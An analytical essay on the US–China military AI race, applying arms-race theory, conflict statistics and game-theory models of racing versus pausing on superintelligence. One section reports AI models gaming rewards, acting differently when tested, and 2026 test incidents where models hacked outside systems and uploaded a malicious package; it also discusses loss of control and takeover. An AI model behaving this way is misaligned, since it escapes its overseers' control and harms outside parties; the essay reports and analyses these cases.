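Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it hopeless to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. He said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belong on one side or the other, even if the line between them is blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon and offers a test. A weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts pass this test, and short-range aircraft pass in part, since they can cover an advance but cannot reach far into the other country.

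Some AI weapons can serve either defense or attack, depending on where they are deployed. A drone with a 20-mile range, launched from a Taiwanese beach, can hit landing craft but cannot reach the Chinese mainland. The same drone on a Chinese landing ship would be part of an invasion. Jervis gives an older example from 1973, when Egypt could not have attacked Israel without its anti-aircraft missiles, which were defensive weapons.

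Software cannot be classed as offensive or defensive, because it has no range and the same program is equally useful to an invader and a defender. Outsiders also cannot see it. Jervis argued that distinct offensive weapons give other states warning, since a state planning an attack must first build them, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise. An army that can turn a surveillance drone into an attack drone with a software update and a small warhead gives much less warning.

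Jervis combines his two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm like aggressors, and arms races are likely | A dilemma remains, but peaceful states can both be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

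Military AI built for attack is mostly hard to tell apart from military AI built for defense, and whether the technology favors attackers or defenders is in dispute. Europe before 1914 came close to the case where the two are hard to tell apart and attackers have the advantage. Jervis thinks that in most periods of history they have been hard to tell apart but defenders have had the advantage.

A peaceful government also finds it hard to prove that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive arms differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, every state buys defensive arms, even those with bad intentions, so buying them reveals little. With AI, the first condition, that offensive and defensive arms differ, is the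 harder one to meet.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson put the circle of fear into mathematics. Let x be one state's level of arms and y its rival's. Richardson wrote the speed at which each level changes as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The number k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms. The number a measures how much the cost of a state's own forces slows its arming, an effect that grows with the size of those forces. The last term, g, is the arming a state would do out of grievance or ambition even if its rival had no weapons. Here both states have the same k, a and g, but Richardson allowed them to differ.

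The arms race stops when neither state's arms are growing or shrinking. With identical states this happens at x = y = g/(a − k). If a and g are both 1, each state settles at 2 when k is 0.5 and at 10 when k is 0.9, so a reaction less than twice as strong produces five times the arms. At k = 1 cost no longer outweighs the reaction, and arms grow without limit. The condition that k is below a expresses Jervis's test in algebra. When defence is cheap, each reply is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, so k stays below a. Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well.

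Early on, an arms race that will level off looks much like one that will keep growing. If both states start with no arms and time is measured in years, then after one year each has 0.95 units of arms at k = 0.9, 1 unit at k = 1 and 1.05 units at k = 1.1. After 20 years, each has 8.6, 20 and 64 units respectively. Even if Richardson's equations described the race between the United States and China perfectly, someone watching their budgets in 2026 could not tell from a year or two of growth which kind of race it was.

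Hidden capabilities may raise k, the strength of a state's response to its rival's arms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Planners therefore have to guess at a rival's capabilities, and they fear guessing too low more than guessing too high. If they habitually assume that a rival has twice what it really has, a state with a k of 0.5 behaves as if its k were 1, and the ceiling on the arms race disappears. A fixed allowance for secret programmes would do less harm, because it would raise g, the part of a state's arming that doesn't depend on its rival's arms, and a higher g lifts the ceiling without removing it.

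Secrecy can also prevent escalation, because a state cannot react to an advance that it never notices. But governments usually publish their AI budgets and strategies while hiding test results, so a rival sees reason for alarm but not the evidence that might reassure it. Similarly, in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour until satellite photographs showed that there was none.

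In the model, restraint by one side can substantially lower both sides' arms levels. If k is 0.9 and one state gives up its grievance, lowering its g from 1 to 0 while its rival's stays at 1, their levels fall from 10 each to about 4.7 and 5.3. Neither state has to trust the other for this to work. However, Richardson's states react without planning ahead, and none attacks another for being weak.

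### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations describe a race in spending, which could exhaust both sides without leading to war. Political scientists have studied past disputes to find out whether arms races do lead to war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes involving major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the rates at which the two states' military spending had been rising beforehand, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

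Other researchers doubted Wallace's very large gap of 82 per cent against 4. He counted pairs of states, so one world war could appear as many separate wars. His index multiplied the two states' rates of arming, so it could be high even when one state was arming very fast and the other only a little. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) criticised the coding and the index and repeated the test on serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race (23 per cent) and 9 of 73 without one (12 per cent). The difference is in the same direction as Wallace's, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance.

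*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) tested different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes and found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination. Leaving out the pairs of disputing countries from the world wars changed little. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had listed as ending peacefully were between countries that were at war within five years. This is a good reason to count later disputes as well as the first, though other causes could also intervene within five years.

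All these studies start from disputes, so they would miss any arms race that frightened states out of starting one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem by starting from pairs of rival states and looking for arms races among them, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) then found that arms races were associated with war among established rivals, but much less so among other states. The United States and China fit the description of established rivals better than most pairs of states do.

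Even so, arming may be a symptom of hostility rather than a cause of war. Two governments that expect to fight will both arm and may then fight, in which case the race was a sign of the coming war but did not cause it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted tests that could tell whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing rivals with other rivals helps, but the most hostile rivals are likely to arm fastest. Wallace concluded only that arms races are at least an early warning, and may be central to escalation. The statistics make it hard to believe that arms races usually bring peace, but they do not show how many wars would have been avoided if the same rivals had armed less.

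If arms races cause wars, limits on AI weapons would make war between the United States and China less likely, even if the two still disagreed about Taiwan. If arms races are mostly symptoms of political disputes, limits would save money and perhaps prevent accidents, but the danger of war would remain until the two governments managed their dispute over Taiwan.

### When arming is the right choice

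In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser, a political scientist who builds on Jervis, distinguishes arms races that are a state's best option from those that are mistakes. He argues that a government should compare arming with its alternatives, given its relative power, the balance of attack and defence, and what it can reasonably believe about its rival's motives. Sometimes arming is the best choice even though the rival will respond, because holding back would leave the state more exposed. War may then follow the race, but the dangerous situation caused both. A race is a mistake when the government missed a safer option, for instance because arms makers or military services exaggerated the threat.

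The case for arming is strongest when the rival wants conquest. After the First World War, Britain and France worried that a sharp reaction to German rearmament would start an unnecessary conflict. Jervis thinks their caution would have let everyone feel safe if Germany had been content with its borders, but it was not. In January 1939, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain pointed out to Mussolini that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully, and asked why Hitler could want more arms. By then Britain and France had already lost time through restraint. In Richardson's equations, reducing one's own arms works because the rival reduces its arms too, which Hitler would not have done.

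A government rarely knows whether its rival is insecure or aggressive. Conciliation calms an insecure state, which would arm if confronted, but it gives an aggressor an opportunity. China is harder still to judge because it may want different things in different places. Nothing suggests that it plans to invade the United States, but it claims Taiwan and prepares for a war over it. An American government that cut back everywhere to reassure Beijing could make an invasion of Taiwan more tempting. If Cogan and Panda are right, large numbers of short-range drones on Taiwan would make an invasion harder without threatening Chinese cities, and so would satisfy both Glaser and Jervis. A general pursuit of "dominance" is much harder to defend on these grounds, because dominance includes the power to attack.

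### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, believes something close to the threat exaggeration Glaser warned about has happened with AI. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". A race needs two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of this story almost only in the West. In those versions, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, or the superintelligence that might follow. In 2025, he and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that China's leaders had not made it a national priority. They argued that there was a race to AGI, but that it was between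 American companies.

Later evidence mostly supports the view that China is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state effort would need. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

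AI companies have used the claim that America must beat China to argue against safety rules and for government contracts. An advocacy website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians of both parties make the claim too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator both making it at the same hearing in May 2025. People who profit from a claim may still be right, and some of this one's most vocal supporters sincerely believe it, but their financial interest is a reason to look for evidence that comes from China.

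Some of that evidence goes against Ó hÉigeartaigh. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. A secret state programme would not appear in a published plan. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

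Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "race" for different contests. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is weak. The evidence for a military race is much stronger, because China's white paper ties its military AI to what other armed forces are doing, and Hegseth himself uses the word "race". The contests are also connected, because American companies build models to beat each other and the Pentagon puts those models into its forces within 30 days. A Chinese general who sees American forces improving quickly can ask for a response without believing in AGI. A security dilemma can therefore arise between two states with different goals.

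The race to AGI could still become real because people believe in it. In their 2018 paper *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners and raise the risk of conflict. American officials who believe that China is racing restrict its access to chips and announce a drive for dominance, which gives Chinese officials a reason to race. Transformer reports a small example from July 2025, when the Trump administration published its plan for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

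Richardson's model illustrates how much could depend on China's choice. If a and g stay at 1, but the United States reacts strongly, with a k of 1.5, and China mildly, with a k of 0.5, the race still has a ceiling, at 10 for the United States and 6 for China, because the two k values multiplied together are below 1. If Chinese officials came to believe the American story and their k rose to two-thirds, there would be no ceiling. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a race can stay limited when one government reacts strongly and the other mildly, and that a small increase in the milder reaction can remove the limit.

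## When the technology endangers both sides

In Richardson's equations, a state's weapons alarm its rival but do not harm their owner. Many AI researchers fear that the most advanced AI will be different, because a superintelligence that escaped control could do as much harm to its makers as to their enemies.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a shared danger gives rivals a reason to stop. People who want to press on usually argue that if their side does not build the technology, the other side will. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the website LessWrong, they are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

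### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety to build the most powerful AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the case for racing with the numbers below. State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

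| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when both could have had 3 by holding back. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

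The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the AI race, properly understood, looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone, and what each state expects of the other decides which outcome they reach. In this situation, called a stag hunt, governments mainly need to reassure each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would have to change the rewards, for example by punishing cheating.

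Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first table to the second in three steps. They first cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes disaster more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. That may be true of technical work, but more advanced models do not help governments write laws and treaties faster.

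Next, they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may require a lead of many AI generations rather than one. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers further.

The first step alone does not change the game. With a mutual race worth 1 and holding back alone worth 0, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does, and both sides only end up worse off. Even if a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state would still be tempted to race whenever it expected its rival to hold back. The second step produces a tie, at 3 each. Only the third step turns the game into a stag hunt, and a defender of racing can dispute the payoff of 5. But the case is stronger than the table suggests, because a state racing alone can also lose control of its AI, so the danger should lower the lone racer's payoff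 too.

### How much safety to give up

The earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams do not care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

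Suppose that n teams are racing to build a powerful AI, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Cutting s by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. Winning safely instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If their enmity falls by half, both teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. With five teams at maximum enmity,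 the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and in the two-team example the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Satellite photographs calmed American fears of a missile gap because they showed that the Soviet Union was behind, whereas in a close race better information shows how close it is. Knowing that a rival has paused is different from knowing how capable it is, and could be reassuring in any race.

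In this model, teams cut corners because safety work slows them down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the same idea in politics, the belief that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He doubts that oversight always slows development, since some companies report that well-designed rules help them work faster. Where that is true, teams have less reason to cut corners than Armstrong and his co-authors assume. Bitter enemies would also be more careful if they thought a disaster was worse than defeat, but the model rules this out by giving both outcomes the lowest possible value, 0.

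### Taking the racers at their word

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises behind such proposals, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a government with these beliefs should be afraid to race.

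A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of its owner if it got out of control. Pursuing such an advantage also makes losing control more likely, because the leader has to improve its AI extremely fast to outrun every rival, and safety methods that worked on one generation may fail on the next before anyone has time to develop new ones. It is therefore hard to believe both that superintelligence will decide the competition between great powers and that losing control of it would be manageable. Even if the AI obeys, whoever commands it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, parliament and army. Rivals who foresee this might also try to steal or sabotage the project before it is complete.

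Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival holds back with probability q, a state expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one in nine. They infer that a pause could work even if the means of verifying it were far from perfect. But the threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. With those in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a state should hold back only if its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

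They also admit that fear of extinction is not always enough to make a state hold back. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if they stop, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate them. If they think domination is as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement helps by lowering the 20 per cent. It appeals to governments that can live with a world in which nobody has superintelligence, and the argument assumes that states are like this by treating them as defensive realists. A government that always wants more power, as states do in Mearsheimer's theory, would find restraint less attractive.

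### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a model taken from any of these authors. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing AI slowly and safely, so one of them still wins in the end. Winning is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is 2, the gap between losing and catastrophe is twice the gap between winning and losing. Each state that races adds an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 90 per cent of the time.

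If both pause, each expects 0.5. If A races alone, the world has an 85 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe, so A expects 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C, and B expects 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C, or 0.085 − 0.15C. If both race, the chance of escaping is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2775. Each state then expects 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C, or about 0.361 − 0.2775C.

If the other state pauses, A does better by racing only when 0.765 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C must be below 0.265 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.77. If the other state races, A does better by racing only when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than 0.085 − 0.15C, which means C must be below 0.276 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2.17. The table gives A's payoffs on either side of these thresholds.

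| C | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses, B races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.37 | −0.47 | Pausing is always best |

From row to row, the states take a graver view of the catastrophe, while the weapons and the rivalry stay the same. That change alone is enough to make both states unwilling to enter a race that neither could otherwise leave. In the stag hunt, the trust they need also depends on C. When C is 1.8, a state should pause only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will, but when C is 2, 38 per cent is enough.

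The thresholds rise as the risk falls. If each racer adds only a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, C has to exceed 7.1 for pausing to make sense when the rival also pauses, and 7.5 for pausing to be best whatever the rival does. At 1 per cent, both thresholds are between 39 and 40. A leader who thinks human extinction hundreds of times worse than coming second would still pause. Someone who believed the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" would have a negative C, and would race at all three levels of risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

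What a pause leads to matters almost as much. In the example, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state because one of them will eventually win. If both could instead keep the present balance for good, and each valued that at 0.8, racing against a pausing rival would be worse than pausing even with C at 0, because racing would yield only 0.765. Katzke and Futerman have something close to this lasting balance in mind. A lasting agreement would therefore be easier to keep than a temporary truce before the race resumes.

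### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model, in which one state can be ahead, to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. The model has four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where it does not matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result of the race harder to predict from the capability gap.

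A state that races and wins has an estimated 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The figure is a judgement based on opinion surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of some 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction itself are nearer 5 per cent.

Let P be the rival's chance of winning if both states take equal care. In the authors' formulas, a state whose rival pauses should also pause once C exceeds

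(W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the rival races, pausing is best once C exceeds

(0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × P − 1

For equal rivals, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, a world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds the states face a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above 8.9 both states pause, which they call Safe Harmony.

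The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides took equal care. Once C passes about 1, the frontrunner does best to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chances from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent by racing against a cautious frontrunner, and it will do so until C reaches about 3.7. If the United States is far ahead, it has less reason to race than China does, but American planners have reason to doubt that China would pause if they did.

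The world of Trust is much wider here than the stag hunt in the worked example, because Roussel and his co-authors assume that only the winner's AI can go wrong. Under that assumption, pausing while the other state races cuts the danger only from 15 per cent to about 12, compared with a cut from about 28 per cent to 15 in the worked example. The authors acknowledge that the result would change if the loser went on to build its own system. If a careless second-placed state can also lose control, pausing unilaterally is more worthwhile than they calculate.

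Two other changes make restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, the thresholds for equal rivals fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when luck matters more.

### What the result rests on

Governments act on their own estimates of C, and rivals' estimates may differ. In the worked example, a leader who estimates C at 1 always races, and one who estimates it at 3 always pauses. When the two face each other, the cautious leader expects a payoff of −0.37, compared with 0.5 from a mutual pause. Persuading only one government of the danger can therefore leave it worse off by its own estimate.

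Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived danger is growing. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Much of this evidence concerns scientists and the public. President Trump has since cancelled Biden's order, and Hegseth's sentence about speed and alignment amounts to a claim that C, the chance of catastrophe, is low. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. That affiliation does not affect their algebra, but it is a reason to treat their reading of the trend with some care.

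RAND researchers are less hopeful. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks seem greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The three researchers expect incentives to favour speed until governments have ways to coordinate based on a shared knowledge of the dangers. Their model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it leaves out the possibility that nobody does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that accounting for cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These researchers agree with Roussel and his co-authors that the perceived danger has to be large enough compared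 with the prize for countries to cooperate, and Roussel's group concedes that the room for a moratorium is limited at present.

Most of the models have two players, but the real contest has more. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of these could compete at the frontier today, but several American companies can, and they race each other as well as China. Roussel's group expects extra players to shrink the range in which pausing is rational. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would also have to bind companies whose investors reward them for being first.

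A state can respond to its rival's pause only if it can see it. In the stag hunt, a secret pause does no good because the rival still expects a race. Outsiders could check a pause on superintelligence more easily if building it continues to require huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

### Evidence that people could lose control

This argument depends on superintelligence being hard to control. Doubts about control usually start with how developers train AI. They reward a model for good results, but capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also shapes what a model does without revealing why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. More power and resources would help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong one might seek them and resist being switched off, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile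 to humans. Testing may not reveal a model's goals either. Rendall and colleagues report that the leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according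 to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In August, OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI models, each published a report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward.

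These incidents are good evidence only that precautions failed at leading companies and that capable models continued past signs that they should stop. Anthropic's testers had assigned the models hacking tasks, and a human configuration error had given them a way out. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A model that overreaches while doing a task it was given is very different from one that irreversibly resists its operators. Haste may have contributed to the configuration error, but ordinary carelessness could also explain it.

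The evidence for the larger danger consists mostly of arguments and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But forecasting the effects of AI takes a different skill from understanding how it works. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, and slower improvement would leave more time to notice mistakes. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large threat to human existence or that it posed none.

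Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that viruses were dangerous even when they were hard to conceive of. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules the danger out, but it does not indicate how large the danger is. A government can see that the risk matters without a precise figure, as the 1 per cent case in the worked example shows, but it needs one to decide how much military advantage to give up, and nobody can supply it.

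### The three risks of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers, two of them familiar from earlier arms races. The United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win, and the race could start a war. Racing would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, make the balance of power harder to judge and raise fears that it was about to shift, perhaps to the point where one state attacked before its rival could finish the race. The third danger, which has no precedent, is that AI itself escapes control, in which case no state would win.

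Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to go to war to prevent it, but they are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing them that it is close might make them more careful with their own systems but also more alarmed by their rival's.

Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to buy time for safety. He assumed that China would not attack first, that Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and that an American government would care about safety once it was ahead. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration, and add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

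Their own first recommendation is that countries research safety together, and that each share what it learns even if the other does not. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Similarly, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This reasoning holds even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state benefits from sharing its safety methods whether or not its rival does the same. However, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon, so governments would have to choose what to share.

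Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and two others discussed above, one with only Hellrigel-Holderbaum and one with Roussel. The agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Why the argument is weaker for most military AI

Most of the AI that armed forces use today does narrow tasks, such as recognising vehicles, steering a drone or predicting when an engine will fail. A faulty targeting program can kill the wrong people, but it cannot take over the state that owns it or that state's enemy. Such a failure may be dreadful for its victims and still do both governments far less harm than losing a war would.

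In the worked example, suppose that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of an accident that lowers the racer's payoff by 0.1 but does not stop it from winning. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.015, or 0.885, compared with 0.5 if both states pause. If the other state races, racing yields 0.5 − 0.015, or 0.485, compared with 0.1 for pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and the two states would gain only 0.015 each by both pausing instead of both racing. A state has good reason to test such software, because failures hurt its own forces, but little reason to give it up.

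Limits on ordinary AI would also be harder to agree on. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research, which holds that agreements work best when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not used throughout the economy and army. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. They think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nothing else would yet depend on it, though they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. They recommend separate agreements for drones, automated cyberattacks and biological weapons.

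The two kinds of AI overlap. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a flaw in a general model could reach military planning and cyber operations before anyone has found it. Narrow systems can also endanger both sides without escaping control, if a false alarm or drone error starts a war that neither government wanted.

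## How speed and automation can start or widen a war

A false alarm starts a war only if someone acts on it before anyone finds the mistake. On 26 September 1983, a screen in a Soviet bunker indicated that the United States had launched a missile (World Economic Forum, 2018). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to judge the warning, and he correctly decided that the computers were wrong. Armed forces buy AI partly to shorten the time such decisions take, and when one government does this, its rival comes under pressure to do the same.

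### How the time to think disappears

Suppose two fleets face each other in a crisis, and each needs ten minutes to detect an attack, check it and fire back. One installs software that cuts this to one minute. Its admirals may want only to defend their ships, but the other fleet could now lose its launchers while its officers are still checking. That fleet has to speed up too. Its sensors and computers already work in seconds, so it can save time mainly by giving people less time to think. Both sides end up with less human review, though neither government intended this.

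Military planners say that a person is "in the loop" if nothing fires without their approval, "on the loop" if the system fires by itself but they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it fires by itself and they cannot stop it. Some defences already leave people out of the loop because waiting for a person would make them too slow to work. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, cites systems that shoot down rockets fired at armoured vehicles and programs that fight off cyberattacks. A tank that destroys an incoming rocket is unlikely to start a war. Automatic air defence on a warship is riskier because it may misidentify an airliner as a missile, and automatic retaliation would be riskier still.

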